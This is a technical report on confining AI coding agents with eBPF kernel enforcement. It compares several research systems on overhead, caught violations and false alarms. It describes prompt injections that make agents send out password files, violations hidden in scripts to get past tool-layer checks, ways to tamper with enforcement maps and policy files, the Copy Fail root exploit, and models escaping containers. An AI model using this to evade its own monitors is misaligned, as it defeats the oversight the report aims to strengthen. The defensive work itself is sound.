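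LSM hooks probably add little overhead to the computation itself. When a program starts using a GPU, it opens the GPU's device files and has the driver set up memory and a command queue. After that, it can usually submit work by writing commands directly to the queue, without a system call. The GPU then multiplies matrices in its own memory. The Linux kernel takes little part in this, so the hooks have few events to check.

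System calls matter more when a model is being loaded or its output is being sent than during the computation itself. Loading a 100-gigabyte model in 1-megabyte pieces takes 100,000 reads. If enforcement adds half a microsecond to each, as ActPlane does to a write, loading takes 0.05 seconds longer. A busy server might send 5,000 small pieces of text per second as the model generates them. If enforcement adds the same time to each send, it would use 2.5 milliseconds of every second, or 0.25% of one core. Even this small amount of work can delay a response if the GPU is waiting for that core to prepare its next batch.

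Training on many small files is the most likely exception. If the loading processes open 10,000 images per second under 32 ActPlane rules, the checks take about 6% of one core. The GPU doesn't slow down as long as those processes keep up, but if they were already struggling to, it would wait for data. The 41% result for small storage requests is a reason for caution, although it comes from tracing rather than enforcement. Packing the images into a few large files would avoid most of the opens, and many training systems already do this for speed.

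### What a sound test would report

A better test would start from recorded sessions of real agents doing tasks such as fixing bugs and analysing data. It would report the time spent waiting for the model separately, and count the opens, launches, reads, writes and connections so that others could estimate the overhead for their own workloads. It would also include enough runs to show how much the results vary.

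The whole-task measurements of ActPlane and BPFence don't include the delay from refused actions, although a working policy should refuse some. When the kernel refuses an action, the model has to read the error and try something else, which takes at least one more turn. If that turn takes 2 to 10 seconds, one mistaken refusal adds 0.3 to 1.7% to a ten-minute session. The upper end of that range is as much as all the checks added in ActPlane's replay. A strict policy with many false alarms could slow an agent down far more than its eBPF programs do.

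The test should also run many agents at once, so that they compete for the same maps and ring buffers. The per-call tests of ActPlane ran on one core, and the file loops gave each system one task at a time, so neither would show the slowdown from this competition. The test should also report the 99th-percentile and maximum delays, because an average or median would not show occasional long delays. If an agent opens 20,000 files, the slowest 1% is still 200 opens.

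Tests should report both elapsed time and processor time, including the processor time used by the user-space process that reads the events. The kernel counters that Galletta used can measure the eBPF programs' share. According to groundcover, these counters add about 20 ns to each run of an eBPF program, so testers should switch them off while timing the workload.

Finally, the test should also time an ordinary database or web server running next to the agents, with enforcement on and off, because eBPF can slow programs it isn't aimed at. groundcover cites a 2024 study in which memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory, lost 1.5 to 10.1% of its throughput to eBPF tracing that wasn't aimed at it. The loss depended on whether the filter that skipped unrelated processes ran before, inside or after the eBPF program.

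## Which harmful actions does kernel enforcement stop, and which does it miss?

Kernel enforcement works best on rules that name a file, a program or a server. Zheng and colleagues measured how many of developers' instructions to agents can take this form. They collected 84 `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` files, in which developers tell coding agents how to work on a project, from 64 popular open-source repositories. About a third of the 2,116 statements in these files only describe the project. The other 1,361 require, forbid or set conditions on something the agent does. Zheng and colleagues call these policies and sort them by the information needed to check them.

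| What the check needs | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One event | 29% | Never push to the main branch |
| Several events | 16% | Run the full test suite before committing |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer `const` over `let` |
| The agent's reasoning or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |

Zheng and colleagues describe 83% of the policies as observable by the system, but that figure includes the rules about file contents, which ActPlane doesn't check. ActPlane can enforce only the 607 policies about one or several events, or 45% of the total.

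Going by the study's percentages, only about 80 of those 607 specify every command and path they refer to and so can be enforced as written. Enforcing the rest requires knowing the project or the current task, such as which directory holds "upstream source code". A fixed set of rules written without reading the project would therefore cover about 6% of what these developers ask for.

The study covers working habits more than dangers. An agent that writes `let` instead of `const` does no harm, while a company that mainly fears stolen keys may find that most of its rules are about files and connections. The 45% is a fair estimate of how much of a typical instruction file the kernel could enforce, but not of the share of harmful actions it could stop.

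Enforceable rules were rarer still in OctoBench, where Zheng and colleagues found a suitable rule on the checklists for only 21 of the 217 coding tasks. On those 21 tasks, ActPlane raised the score for doing what the user asked by 9.9 points and the compliance score by 2.8 points, compared with no enforcement. With so few tasks, the smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

### Direct and indirect actions

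To test whether ActPlane catches violations, Zheng and colleagues chose 38 of the 607 policies and had a coding agent produce five recorded sessions for each. Two sessions obey the policy but deliberately stay close to its boundary. The other three break it through a direct tool call, a script the agent wrote earlier, or a supporting file that a harmless-looking command triggers. A different model translated the policies into rules without seeing the sessions. The tested agent then continued each session for up to five steps.

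| System | Violations handled correctly (of 114) | Permitted sessions left alone (of 76) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model that reviews each tool call | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Fixed text patterns applied to tool calls | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

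A system that did nothing would score 40%, because it would leave all 76 permitted sessions alone. The three checks at the prompt or tool layer scored only slightly higher. They did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations, but they caught almost none of those hidden in supporting files and few of those in scripts. ActPlane's advantage comes mainly from catching these indirect violations.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a second model reviews commands before they run. With its default settings, Auto Mode stopped 315 of 344 recorded attacks by coding agents, but it did not detect attacks inside scripts. The two research teams used different benchmarks and systems, so tool-layer checks in general probably have this weakness.

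### What counts as a correct outcome

The 53.7% score for ActPlane without explanations depends on whether the agent returned to compliance, so it doesn't show that nearly half of the harmful actions went through. This version used the same kernel engine as the full version and detected 86 of the 114 violations, compared with the full version's 88. But an agent that receives only "operation not permitted" often fails to identify what it did wrong, so only 27 of the 86 detected violations counted as correct. In some of the other 59, the kernel may have blocked the action completely.

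With explanations, 86 of 88 detected violations counted as correct. Zheng and colleagues conclude that feedback turns detection into compliance. Feedback very likely helps, but the comparison exaggerates its effect because many ActPlane rules only notify the agent, and these rules do nothing without a message. This probably also explains why the version without explanations disturbed only one permitted session, while the full version disturbed 18. Zheng and colleagues use the version without explanations to represent an ordinary sandbox, but a sandbox that refused every violation it detected would prevent more.

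The score can also overstate what enforcement prevented. A language model judged every session, and it was told to accept a visible report of a violation as a correct outcome if the report makes the agent aware of the policy. The agent doesn't have to finish the task or undo anything. An agent that commits untested code and then reads "run the tests first" can therefore count as a success. This standard is reasonable for rules about working habits, but not for rules meant to prevent password leaks.

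The judge seems to have followed these instructions well. In the main test, the judge and the tested agent both used Qwen3.6-27B. When a DeepSeek model took over both roles, ActPlane scored 77.4% and the ranking of the systems stayed the same. Human reviewers agreed with all the judgments that the judge had flagged as doubtful and with 50 random ones. Agreement on all 50 random judgments is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%, which is too small to explain ActPlane's lead.

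The quality of the rules matters more than the quality of the judge. Rules that are too narrow miss violations, and rules that are too broad disrupt permitted work. For the 28 sessions in which ActPlane missed a violation, Zheng and colleagues showed the translating model what had happened and let it revise each rule once. With the revised rules, ActPlane handled 26 of the 28 correctly. However, they reran only those sessions, so they didn't test whether the revised rules would disrupt more permitted work.

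### The safety tasks

A separate test, using OpenAgentSafety, comes closer to measuring prevented harm. Its 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks require something unsafe, such as sending out credentials or wiping system settings. Before each task, a model wrote ActPlane rules based on the task's description. Afterward, an independent program checked the files and services the agent left behind.

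Without enforcement, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. ActPlane terminated the unsafe operation in 78 of these but not in the other 28. The agent behaved safely without enforcement in the remaining 255 tasks, and ActPlane's rules fired on about 41 (16%) of them.

The test was easier than many real attacks in one respect, because the task described the harmful action and the model that wrote the rules could read about it in advance. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page, the user's request mentions only the harmless part of the job. Rules against reading keys or changing accounts might still stop the attack, but nobody could tailor them to it. Even with the harmful action described, the model wrote no rules for 58 tasks because it found nothing in them that the kernel could check.

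The test also had a far higher proportion of unsafe tasks than ordinary work does. If 10 of 1,000 tasks were unsafe, ActPlane would, at the rates in this test, stop about 7 of them and interrupt about 158 of the 990 harmless ones. The real number of interruptions would probably be lower, because the tasks in OpenAgentSafety all take the agent close to something dangerous. But when harm is rare, even a modest false-alarm rate means most interruptions are mistakes.

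### ContractWarden's 19 properties

Cui and colleagues tested ContractWarden against 19 security properties instead of a set of tasks. Some tests checked that a restriction on one task doesn't affect another. Others checked that a `no_egress` restriction follows data through files, pipes and local sockets, that the kernel refuses to send restricted data over new and existing connections, and that protection survives renamed files and reused process IDs. To pass, a test had to produce the right return value and leave no forbidden effect. Each test ran 30 times, and all 570 runs passed.

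Repeating a test can reveal occasional timing faults, but 30 clean runs don't rule out a fault that occurs in up to about 10% of runs. The 570 runs also cover only 19 properties, since they repeat the same 19 tests. One of those tests passes by confirming a known gap, the depth limit on directory rules. The results are good evidence that ContractWarden works as designed for the files people list and the paths it covers, but they don't measure how often it would protect a user in practice.

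ActPlane did worse on the same 19 properties. It passed 9, partly satisfied 4, failed 3, didn't support 2 and handled 1 differently. Cui and colleagues ran each test on ActPlane only once. They derived the properties from the threats ContractWarden was built to stop, and they acknowledge that the list suits their own system better. The list leaves out most of what ActPlane does with the order of events, so the score doesn't measure ActPlane's overall quality. The failures still matter to anyone who wants to keep secrets off the network, especially the missing check on data sent over an open connection.

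### False alarms

In ActPlane's test with recorded sessions, the full version disrupted 18 of the 76 permitted ones (24%), while the tool-layer checks disrupted 32 to 37%. False alarms also weaken security, because a user whose harmless work keeps failing has a reason to switch enforcement off.

Tether produced far fewer false alarms with similar information. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, traces the system calls and keeps the changes only if a policy allows them. Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded sessions of coding agents, some of which included a harmful side task. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions, or 4.7%. People wrote its 24 shared rules, and the researchers set file labels and lists of permitted servers for each task. The harmless sessions were also ordinary work rather than deliberate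 near-violations, so the two false-alarm rates aren't directly comparable.

The causes of Tether's 74 false alarms are more informative than the total:

- In 50 sessions, the agent changed a protected file that the task didn't mention, often while installing software.
- In 17 sessions, a command opened a secret file without the agent needing its contents. A text search through a whole directory does this, because it opens every file there.
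- In 7 sessions, the agent contacted a server that the task hadn't declared.

Better rules could prevent many of the alarms about protected files and undeclared servers. Tether could also ask the user before refusing an action. Alarms caused by searches are harder to prevent, because a search that happens to open a password file makes the same system calls as a program that reads the file on purpose. Sistla and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of monitoring system calls, and it also applies to an eBPF program at an LSM hook.

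A stricter policy doesn't solve the problem. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that sits outside a small virtual machine and checks everything the agent sends out of it. When the monitor refused every action that its policy couldn't clear, the agent completed 42.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 85.1% when a second language model decided the unclear cases. Attacks on this benchmark succeeded about equally often in both configurations.

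### Effects outside the hooks

The kernel can block an action only if it passes through a hook with an eBPF program attached. In several of the 28 safety tasks that ActPlane missed, Zheng and colleagues found that the rule covered the right kind of harm, but the change happened where there was no such hook. In these tasks, the agent had uploaded a file to a web service or changed a database inside a service's own container.

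When an agent changes something on a remote server, the kernel on the agent's machine handles the change only as network traffic. If Ana's agent connects to her company's code-hosting service, it might read an issue or delete a repository. Both requests go to the same server and are normally encrypted, and a rule at `socket_connect` can only allow or block connections to that server, not individual requests. Running eBPF on the server would be of limited help, because a database program writes to its files on behalf of every client. For an agent that mostly sends email, books travel or manages cloud machines, nearly all the important effects are remote.

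Some local activity also happens without a system call. A process can map a file into its memory and then read or change the contents with ordinary memory instructions. The kernel calls hooks when the process opens and maps the file, but not at each later access. A rule that denies all access to the file still works, because the process has to open the file before mapping it. Tracking where the data goes is harder. Cui and colleagues' Agent-Warden, for example, updates its records after successful read and write calls, which a program doesn't need for a mapped file. ContractWarden attaches labels when a process opens the file, so it depends less on those calls, but none of its 19 tests covers mapped files.

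Work on a GPU is even less visible, because programs submit most of it without system calls. Training a model, running one and mining cryptocurrency can produce much the same events in the kernel. A rule that controls access to the GPU's device files can limit which processes use the GPU, but not what they use it for. Cui and colleagues say that ContractWarden doesn't cover every type of device or every way for processes to exchange data.

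Rules that name a program have a narrower gap. They can miss other programs that do the same job, which Zheng and colleagues exclude from their guarantee. The files those programs write and the connections they open remain visible to the kernel, so a rule that names the protected file or server is more reliable than one that names a command.

### Harm in the content

In other misses among the 28 tasks, the harm was in text the agent wrote, either in a message to a person or in a file it had permission to write. Zheng and colleagues consider both outside ActPlane's purpose, since its rules apply to operations and not to what the agent writes.

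An eBPF program would be poorly suited to judging whether text is harmful. When the `file_open` hook runs, the process hasn't written anything to the file yet. A later hook could inspect the data, but the verifier limits how much analysis the program can do, and a harmful change may be spread over many small writes. Whether code is unsafe also depends on the rest of the program. For example, new code in a web application may be unsafe because no other part of the application checks the user's permissions.

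Programs that inspect source code handle such rules better, and the kernel can make sure that they run. Ana could write an ActPlane rule, like her rule about tests, that blocks `git commit` until a code checker has finished successfully since the last edit. This covers some of the 38% of policies that concern file contents, such as a ban on certain functions. It doesn't help with a misleading email, because no reliable checker exists for that.

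### Permitted actions with a bad purpose

The hardest cases are actions that are harmful only in some situations. For example, an agent should delete a directory of old test data if Ana asks it to clean up the data, but deleting it would be harmful if she only asked for a summary. The kernel receives the same deletion request in both cases and does not receive Ana's instructions.

Ordinary software has layers that help with this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of a web browser. The operating system controls which files the browser may write, and the browser controls which cookies go to which site because it has more information about web pages. An agent turns a general request directly into commands, and there is no established layer in between that has access to the request and can block the commands.

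An eBPF program at an LSM hook has to allow or refuse a write immediately, but sometimes the write's purpose becomes clear only later. Hempel and colleagues describe an agent that sets up a project by following a guide from the internet, which includes installing a script that `git` runs before every commit. Many projects use such scripts, so refusing the write would break legitimate setups. In their example, though, the script tries to send away a private key the first time it runs. An eBPF program that allowed the write could still block the theft if a rule protects the key, but the script would remain in the project. Kairos instead holds the installed script in a temporary copy of the files, lets the agent continue, and discards the script when it tries to steal the key.

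Hempel and colleagues therefore separate confinement, which ensures that every effect passes the monitor, from authorization, which decides what to let through. Their guarantees apply only to confinement. Kairos also receives less information than a tool-call guardrail, which gets a named tool with labelled arguments instead of a file path or a network request. Their tests don't measure how much this matters, because the benchmarks supplied simulated tool calls instead of real file and network operations.

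### The argument that kernel data is not enough

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) is a proposed specification for products that check agents' actions. It divides actions into four classes, and Errico argues that a system based only on eBPF and LSM hooks can fully handle only the forbidden class. The other three depend on what the user asked for and what the agent has done so far. Vendors may not claim compliance with the specification based on kernel monitoring alone.

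| Class of action | Errico's example | His rating of the kernel alone | What stateful kernel rules can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Connecting to a known malicious server | Strong | Refuse it |
| Normally allowed, denied in context | Emailing outsiders after reading customer records | Weak | Refuse it if the records came from a labelled file |
| Normally denied, allowed in context | Deleting records after a request to clean up test data | Not feasible | Permit it only if a trusted program has recorded the request |
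| Too unclear to decide yet | Changing credentials outside the usual maintenance period | Limited | Refuse or report it, but not wait for more information |

Errico is right that the kernel has no access to the user's request, but goes too far in saying that it has no access to a session's context. ActPlane and ContractWarden, which appeared after he wrote, both store part of that context in the kernel. Either can refuse a connection because a process read a protected file ten minutes earlier. This handles the customer-records example if the records are in a local file, but not if they are in a remote database, because the kernel can't distinguish a query for customer records from one for public prices.

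His practical advice still holds despite this correction. He recommends using the kernel as a backstop, behind a check that has access to the tool calls or the conversation. The kernel makes forbidden actions hard to perform, even from inside a script, and the other check interprets what the tool calls or conversation mean.

*AgentKernel* (2026) describes one way to connect semantic checks to kernel enforcement. Before a tool starts, a semantic check uses the agent's purpose, the origin of its input and the tool's declared permissions to produce a list of permitted operations. eBPF programs then enforce that list on every process the tool starts, so a malicious tool can't perform operations outside it. But if the semantic check accepts a bad request, the kernel will permit it too. A tool allowed to read a file and contact a server for a legitimate purpose can also use those permissions to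 cause harm.

### Reading the conversation

AgentSight, the monitor for Claude Code and similar agents, instead collects the missing context itself by copying the agent's messages to and from the model as plain text.

To match the messages with the processes, files and connections that follow, Zheng and colleagues use three clues:

1. The process tree shows which events come from the agent or from a program that it started.
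2. The time shows which events follow a model's response within 100 to 500 milliseconds.
3. The arguments show whether a file name, web address or command in the response appears again in a system call.

A second language model reads the combined record and reports whether the actions fit the agent's task, along with a confidence score.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on an agent told to download and build a program. The program's documentation led to a web page with a hidden instruction, which made the agent send `/etc/passwd` to another server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model used the conversation to correctly identify the action as inconsistent with the task. A simple kernel rule that cuts off the network after any read of `/etc/passwd` would block much of the agent's normal work, because many harmless programs read that file to look up user names.

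The method reduces privacy, which Zheng and colleagues don't discuss. A coding agent's messages can contain the user's words, private source code, command output and any passwords that appeared in them. Whoever runs AgentSight can read all of this in plain text. If the second model runs on another provider's servers, that company receives the record too. Enforcing a kernel rule about one protected file doesn't require any of this information.

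Using a second language model also makes the results less certain, because it may give different answers for the same event and stored state, whereas an eBPF rule always gives the same one. An event that follows a message within half a second may also be unrelated to it, particularly when several agents work at once, although Zheng and colleagues say that their three clues definitively establish cause and effect. The second model also reads text that an attacker may have written and that could mislead it. Kairos has the same weakness in the model that decides its unclear cases. When an attacker kept rewriting the hidden instructions, 8.8% of attacks succeeded against Kairos, compared with 52.4% without a defense. The attacks that got past Kairos involved tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document.

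Zheng and colleagues describe one attack, which AgentSight detected, but don't report how often it misses attacks or raises false alarms. AgentSight's second model also runs in the background, so a warning may come too late.

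## What if the kernel or the enforcement program is compromised?

An eBPF program can restrict an agent only while the agent can't change the program, its rules or the kernel. The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the enforcement to hold.

| Component | What a fault or takeover could lead to |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Changes to kernel memory that pass no hook |
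| Linux kernel | Skipped hooks, or changes to any rule or process |
| Verifier and just-in-time compiler | An eBPF program that damages kernel memory |
| Policy compiler | Enforcement of something other than the written rule |
| Loader or daemon | Missing programs or wrong rules |
| Policy store | Weaker rules at the source |
| Anyone with the privilege to manage eBPF | Detached programs and rewritten maps |

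The policy store includes the files that the loader reads to fill the maps. If Ana keeps her rules in a file in her home directory, the agent can edit the file to weaken them, because it runs with her permissions. The weaker rules would then apply from the next launch. Either root should own the file, or the rules should protect it too.

### What the designers exclude

All three research systems rely on a sound kernel. For ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues write that "kernel compromise, CAP_BPF compromise, and side channels are out of scope". CAP_BPF is the capability to load eBPF programs, and a side channel leaks information indirectly, for example through timing. Galletta excludes "kernel exploits, verifier bugs, or side-channel attacks" and assumes that nobody attacks the monitor itself. Cui and colleagues don't expect ContractWarden to "survive a compromised kernel", and they also exclude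 machines where an attacker has root. ContractWarden's 570 successful test runs therefore don't show whether it can withstand an agent that attacks the kernel.

Zheng and colleagues also leave ActPlane's compiler out of the trusted computing base, arguing that its bugs weaken only the agent's own rules. But the same compiler translates Ana's rules before the agent starts, so a bug could also weaken her `.env` rule. Galletta counts BPFence's compiler, which has about 7,000 lines of code, as trusted.

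Errico states that user-space code can't bypass kernel enforcement without compromising the kernel. This claim is too strong, because root can normally detach an eBPF program without exploiting a flaw.

Kernel enforcement only conditionally meets Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor. ActPlane checks every event that reaches a configured hook, which is weaker than the "always invoked" requirement because actions without a hook aren't checked. An ordinary user can't tamper with the enforcement, but someone with root access or a kernel exploit can. ActPlane's eBPF code is short enough to review thoroughly, at about 1,800 lines, but a complete analysis would also have to cover the kernel.

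### One kernel for the agent and its restrictions

An agent and the eBPF programs that restrict it depend on the same kernel, so a kernel flaw can undermine those restrictions. Alex Zenla, who founded the security company Edera, told LinuxInsider that one critical kernel bug can undermine containers, AppArmor and eBPF at once because they all rely on the Linux kernel. She also cited controlled tests in which frontier models escaped from containers. On a server with many customers, the damage can spread beyond one agent's session because the shared kernel has access to every customer's secrets.

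Edera sells a product that uses a hypervisor to give each workload its own kernel, so Zenla has a commercial reason to stress this weakness. Her reasoning is still sound, and it matches what the three papers exclude. The practical danger depends on how easily an agent can reach an exploitable kernel flaw and how quickly someone can close it. A flaw disclosed in April 2026 gives some evidence on both.

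### Copy Fail

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) let an ordinary program become root. The attack has four steps:

1. A program opens `/usr/bin/su` for reading. The kernel keeps the contents in its page cache, a copy in memory that all processes share.
2. The program opens an `AF_ALG` socket, which gives ordinary programs access to the kernel's encryption code, and uses the `splice` system call to pass it the cached pages.
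3. The program asks the kernel to decrypt some data. The kernel writes four bytes past the end of the output, into the cached copy of `su`. The attacker chooses the bytes and their position, and repeats the step until the attack code is in place.
4. The program runs `su`, which starts with root privileges, and the processor executes the attacker's code.

An eBPF rule against changing `su` wouldn't have stopped this. The program opens the file only for reading, and the kernel's encryption code makes the change without calling a file hook.

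BPF LSM can still block such an attack at an earlier step, without a restart. *How Cloudflare responded to the “Copy Fail” Linux vulnerability* (Arges, Zaman and Islam, 2026) describes how the company did this. Cloudflare normally updates and restarts its servers on a four-week cycle, and the fix hadn't yet reached the kernel version that most of them ran. Its engineers first tried to remove the faulty kernel module, but a trial in a staging datacenter exposed a conflict with other software.

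They then wrote an eBPF program for the `socket_bind` hook, which the kernel calls at the start of the second step. The program allows any request that doesn't involve `AF_ALG`, and allows the rest only if the calling program's path is on a list of permitted programs. Before turning the program on, the engineers used eBPF tracing on hundreds of thousands of servers and found that only one internal service used `AF_ALG` sockets.

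*shirudo*, a talk by Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki at the October 2026 Linux Plumbers Conference, reports that Cloudflare took 26 to 30 hours to protect all its servers. This fits Cloudflare's own timeline, which puts the disclosure at 16:00 UTC on 29 April and the rollout on the evening of 30 April. Restarts with a fixed kernel resumed on 4 May.

### The limits of a quick fix

Cloudflare's engineers could write their rule only after they learned of the flaw, which dated from a 2017 kernel change. If an agent discovers a new flaw, no such rule will be in place to stop it, and this is a realistic concern. Fastabend and colleagues quote a technical report on the 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which agents combined several novel flaws to gain more access and reach the internet. The quoted passage doesn't specify whether any of these flaws were in the kernel.

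A day may also be too long once a flaw is public. Fastabend and colleagues argue that flaws should be mitigated in far less than 24 hours because attackers can now use language models. In the meantime, Cloudflare did have monitoring that flagged an internal test of the exploit within minutes, but an alert doesn't stop a process from becoming root. The quick fix avoids a restart only if BPF LSM is already active.

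Many flaws have no convenient hook. Fastabend and colleagues had language models write eBPF detectors for 489 serious, reproducible vulnerabilities. Of these, 317 loaded and passed their tests, but the team has so far verified only 30 mitigations, or 6% of the 489. That number could rise, since the work isn't finished. But blocking a flaw often also blocks harmless uses of the same code, and the team concludes that a person has to judge whether that is worthwhile.

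Refusing features that the agent doesn't need can protect against flaws that nobody has discovered yet. Ana's Go tests probably don't need the kernel's encryption sockets. A rule that refused those sockets would have blocked Copy Fail before its disclosure.

Galletta includes a BPFence policy for Copy Fail and Fragnesia, a flaw in a different part of the kernel. Both attacks set up an unusual encryption socket and then run a program that starts as root. Refusing the socket is safer than waiting for the second action, because a Copy Fail attacker may alter a program that root runs regularly, and then the attacker's process never has to run it.

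### eBPF's own attack surface

eBPF also gives attackers more kernel code to target. Brown (2024), in *Threat Model and Independent Verifier Audit Examine the Security of eBPF*, announced two reviews sponsored by the eBPF Foundation: a threat model from the security consultancy ControlPlane and an audit of the verifier's code by NCC Group.

A bug in the verifier can lead it to approve a program that attacks the kernel. Rosucci (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of eBPF Security Risks in the Linux Kernel*, explains how the verifier tracks the range of values each register can hold. If a register holds a value between 10 and 30 and the program branches on whether that value exceeds 20, the verifier checks one branch with a range of 10 to 20 and the other with a range of 21 to 30. If it calculates too narrow a range, it can approve a program that writes past the end of a map into other kernel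 memory.

Rosucci analyzes one such flaw, CVE-2021-3490, which an attacker could use to become root. As a second defense, the verifier can add checks to a program's pointer arithmetic to stop unexpected values from moving a pointer out of bounds. Kernel developers have tightened these checks over several versions.

To exploit a verifier flaw, an attacker normally has to load an eBPF program. An agent without special privileges can't load an enforcement program, but it may be able to load a simpler type that filters network traffic on a socket. Ordinary users can load these filters if `kernel.unprivileged_bpf_disabled` is set to 0, but not if it is set to 1 or 2. An administrator can change the setting from 2 at any time, but changing it from 1 requires a restart. There is rarely a good reason to leave it at 0 on a machine that runs agents.

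An attacker could also target the loader, because it has the privileges the agent lacks. ContractWarden's daemon checks who sent each request, but a user ID alone could not distinguish an agent running as Ana from her launcher, because both have the same ID. A safe daemon also has to reject policy changes from any process already under a policy.

Tampering with a map is harder to notice than detaching a program. If a privileged process deletes the map entry for Ana's SSH key, the eBPF program still runs whenever a process opens a file, but it no longer finds the key in the map, so it returns 0 and doesn't block access. An administrator who checks only whether the program is attached would see nothing wrong.

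### Withholding, signing and sealing

The simplest countermeasure is to deny the agent the privilege to manage eBPF. The agent should run as an ordinary user, with no `sudo` access and no way to start privileged containers. An eBPF program can add a second barrier. For example, one of Galletta's policies blocks `bpf` system calls that load a program or create a map.

Signing restricts which programs a privileged process can load. The kernel checks a signature that covers a small loader program and the data it uses, including the eBPF program to be loaded. A program at the `bpf_prog_load` hook can then reject anything without a signature from an approved key. The signature shows only who approved the program, and doesn't prove that the rules are correct or prevent later changes to a map.

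Sealing protects programs and maps after they have loaded, even from root. According to NSA's *Threat Model* for SeaBee, the open-source project aims to stop a privileged user from killing the protected daemon, changing its maps or deleting its eBPF programs. The shirudo proposal starts an eBPF program early in boot to check every `bpf` system call, including those from root. It also labels its own files and eBPF objects, and only processes with the same label can access them. Other programs can't add or remove the label.

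Fastabend and colleagues distinguish recent additions to the kernel from work still to come:

| Mechanism | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reworked signed loader | Verify a program and its data before loading | In the kernel |
| BPF keyring | Hold approved keys and then refuse new ones | In the kernel |
| Labels on objects in the BPF file system | Let an eBPF program protect other eBPF programs and maps | In the kernel |
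| Signed attachment | Cover the step that connects a program to its hook | Proposed |
| Signed removal | Control who can detach or unload a program | Proposed |
| Signed loading for every program type | Close the remaining exceptions | Proposed |
| shirudo | Combine these parts into one platform | Experimental |

The gap at attachment matters because the signed loader currently returns the loaded program to user space, where a compromised loader could fail to attach it. Signing also takes some setup because the BPF keyring is empty and sealed by default. An administrator has to start the machine with a special option, add a key and seal the keyring again.

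None of these measures protects against an attacker who can write to kernel memory, because the labels, keys and rules are stored there. They do make root access less useful to an attacker. In the Copy Fail attack, a sealed enforcement program could keep restricting the new root process until the attacker found a way around the seal.

### Does a failure leave the agent blocked or free?

Enforcement can also fail without an attacker. A system fails closed if a fault blocks the agent, and fails open if the fault leaves the agent unrestricted.

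| Failure | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| ContractWarden can't install a policy at launch | Blocked, because the launch gate stays shut |
| The daemon stops, but its programs stay attached | Restricted by the existing rules |
| The daemon stops and the kernel detaches its programs | Free |
| A map has no room for a new restriction | Free, unless the program refuses the action |
| An update adding restrictions is half applied | Free wherever the new rules are missing |
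| Event records are lost | Still restricted by rules in the kernel |
| A hook is missing on a new kernel | Free for those actions, unless the launcher stops |

Whether enforcement continues after the daemon stops depends on how the daemon attached the eBPF programs. The kernel normally detaches a program when the last process holding its link exits. A daemon can prevent this by pinning the link, which gives it an entry in the BPF file system. The existing rules then survive a crash, but nobody can update them or read the event log until the daemon restarts. None of ContractWarden's 19 tests covers a daemon crash while an agent is running. For stricter protection, a separate supervisor could freeze the agent's cgroup when the daemon stops, but this would also interrupt harmless work.

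#### Full maps

If the map that holds BPFence's deadlines fills up, BPFence only misses an alert. Losing a flag such as `env_read` would be worse, because the kernel uses it to refuse connections. BPFence keeps these flags in a hash map, and the kernel rejects new entries when the map is full. If the eBPF program ignores that error, a process could read `.env` and then connect. Refusing the read when the flag can't be stored would be safer.

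A hostile agent might fill the map on purpose. Child processes receive copies of their parent's flags, so an agent could read `.env` and create thousands of children until the map is full. Limiting the number of processes in the agent's cgroup would prevent this if the map is large enough. BPFence's compiler records the capacity a policy requires, and the daemon won't start with less.

#### Updates and lost records

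When an update to ContractWarden's rules fails, the loader restores the old entries. This avoids a permanent mixture of old and new rules, but a file that Ana has just tried to protect stays accessible until the update succeeds. She needs a clear error message, or she may assume the new rule applies.

BPFence replaces the eBPF programs themselves. The daemon loads the new programs and copies the list of target processes before it detaches the old programs, so no unconfigured program is active. Galletta doesn't mention copying the flags that record earlier actions. If the new programs start without these flags, a process that read `.env` before the update could connect afterwards.

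Lost event records affect enforcement only when user space has to respond. ActPlane's `notify` rules, for example, depend on a message reaching the agent, so if a record is lost, the agent continues without the warning.

#### New kernel versions

A kernel update can remove a function that an eBPF program attaches to, or change the verifier so that it rejects a program it used to accept. Among the 489 attempts in the shirudo experiment, 22 detectors failed because the function was missing or the compiler had merged it into another one, 34 because the verifier rejected them, and 7 because the kernel refused to attach them. Another 89 needed a kernel module that wasn't there. Many of these detectors targeted specific internal functions, which change more often than LSM hooks, so the counts are weak evidence of how often an agent's policy would break.

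Partial failure is the greater danger. If the file program loads but the network program doesn't, Ana's key is safe but every connection goes through. The launcher should stop if any required program fails to attach. If they all attach, it should test the rules before starting the agent. Arges and colleagues give a one-line test for Copy Fail that tries to bind the vulnerable type of socket and should fail with "Operation not permitted". The launcher could similarly try to open a decoy file and connect to a forbidden server, and check that both attempts are blocked.

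## How does it compare with other ways of confining an agent?

Ana could confine her agent in several other ways. Some block individual operations, as BPF LSM does, while others put a second kernel between the agent and the machine. The overhead figures in the table come from different machines and workloads, so they give only a rough idea of how much overhead each method adds.

| Method | Decides on | Remembers earlier events? | Who can install it | Measured cost | What remains if it fails |
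|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPF LSM | The file, program or connection the kernel is about to use | Yes, in BPF maps | Root | 1.9% on replayed agent actions, 6.5% on a kernel build (ActPlane) | Ordinary permissions and other security modules |
| seccomp | The system call's number and raw arguments | No | Any process, for itself and its children | 0.05 µs per call, 0.1–9.9% on server response times | Ordinary permissions and security modules |
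| Landlock | Directory trees and TCP ports | No | Any process, for itself and its children | No visible change in a 92-second scientific run | Ordinary permissions and other security modules |
| AppArmor, SELinux | File paths (AppArmor) or fixed labels (SELinux) | Only through the process's current profile or label | Root | No comparable recent figure | Ordinary permissions and other security modules |
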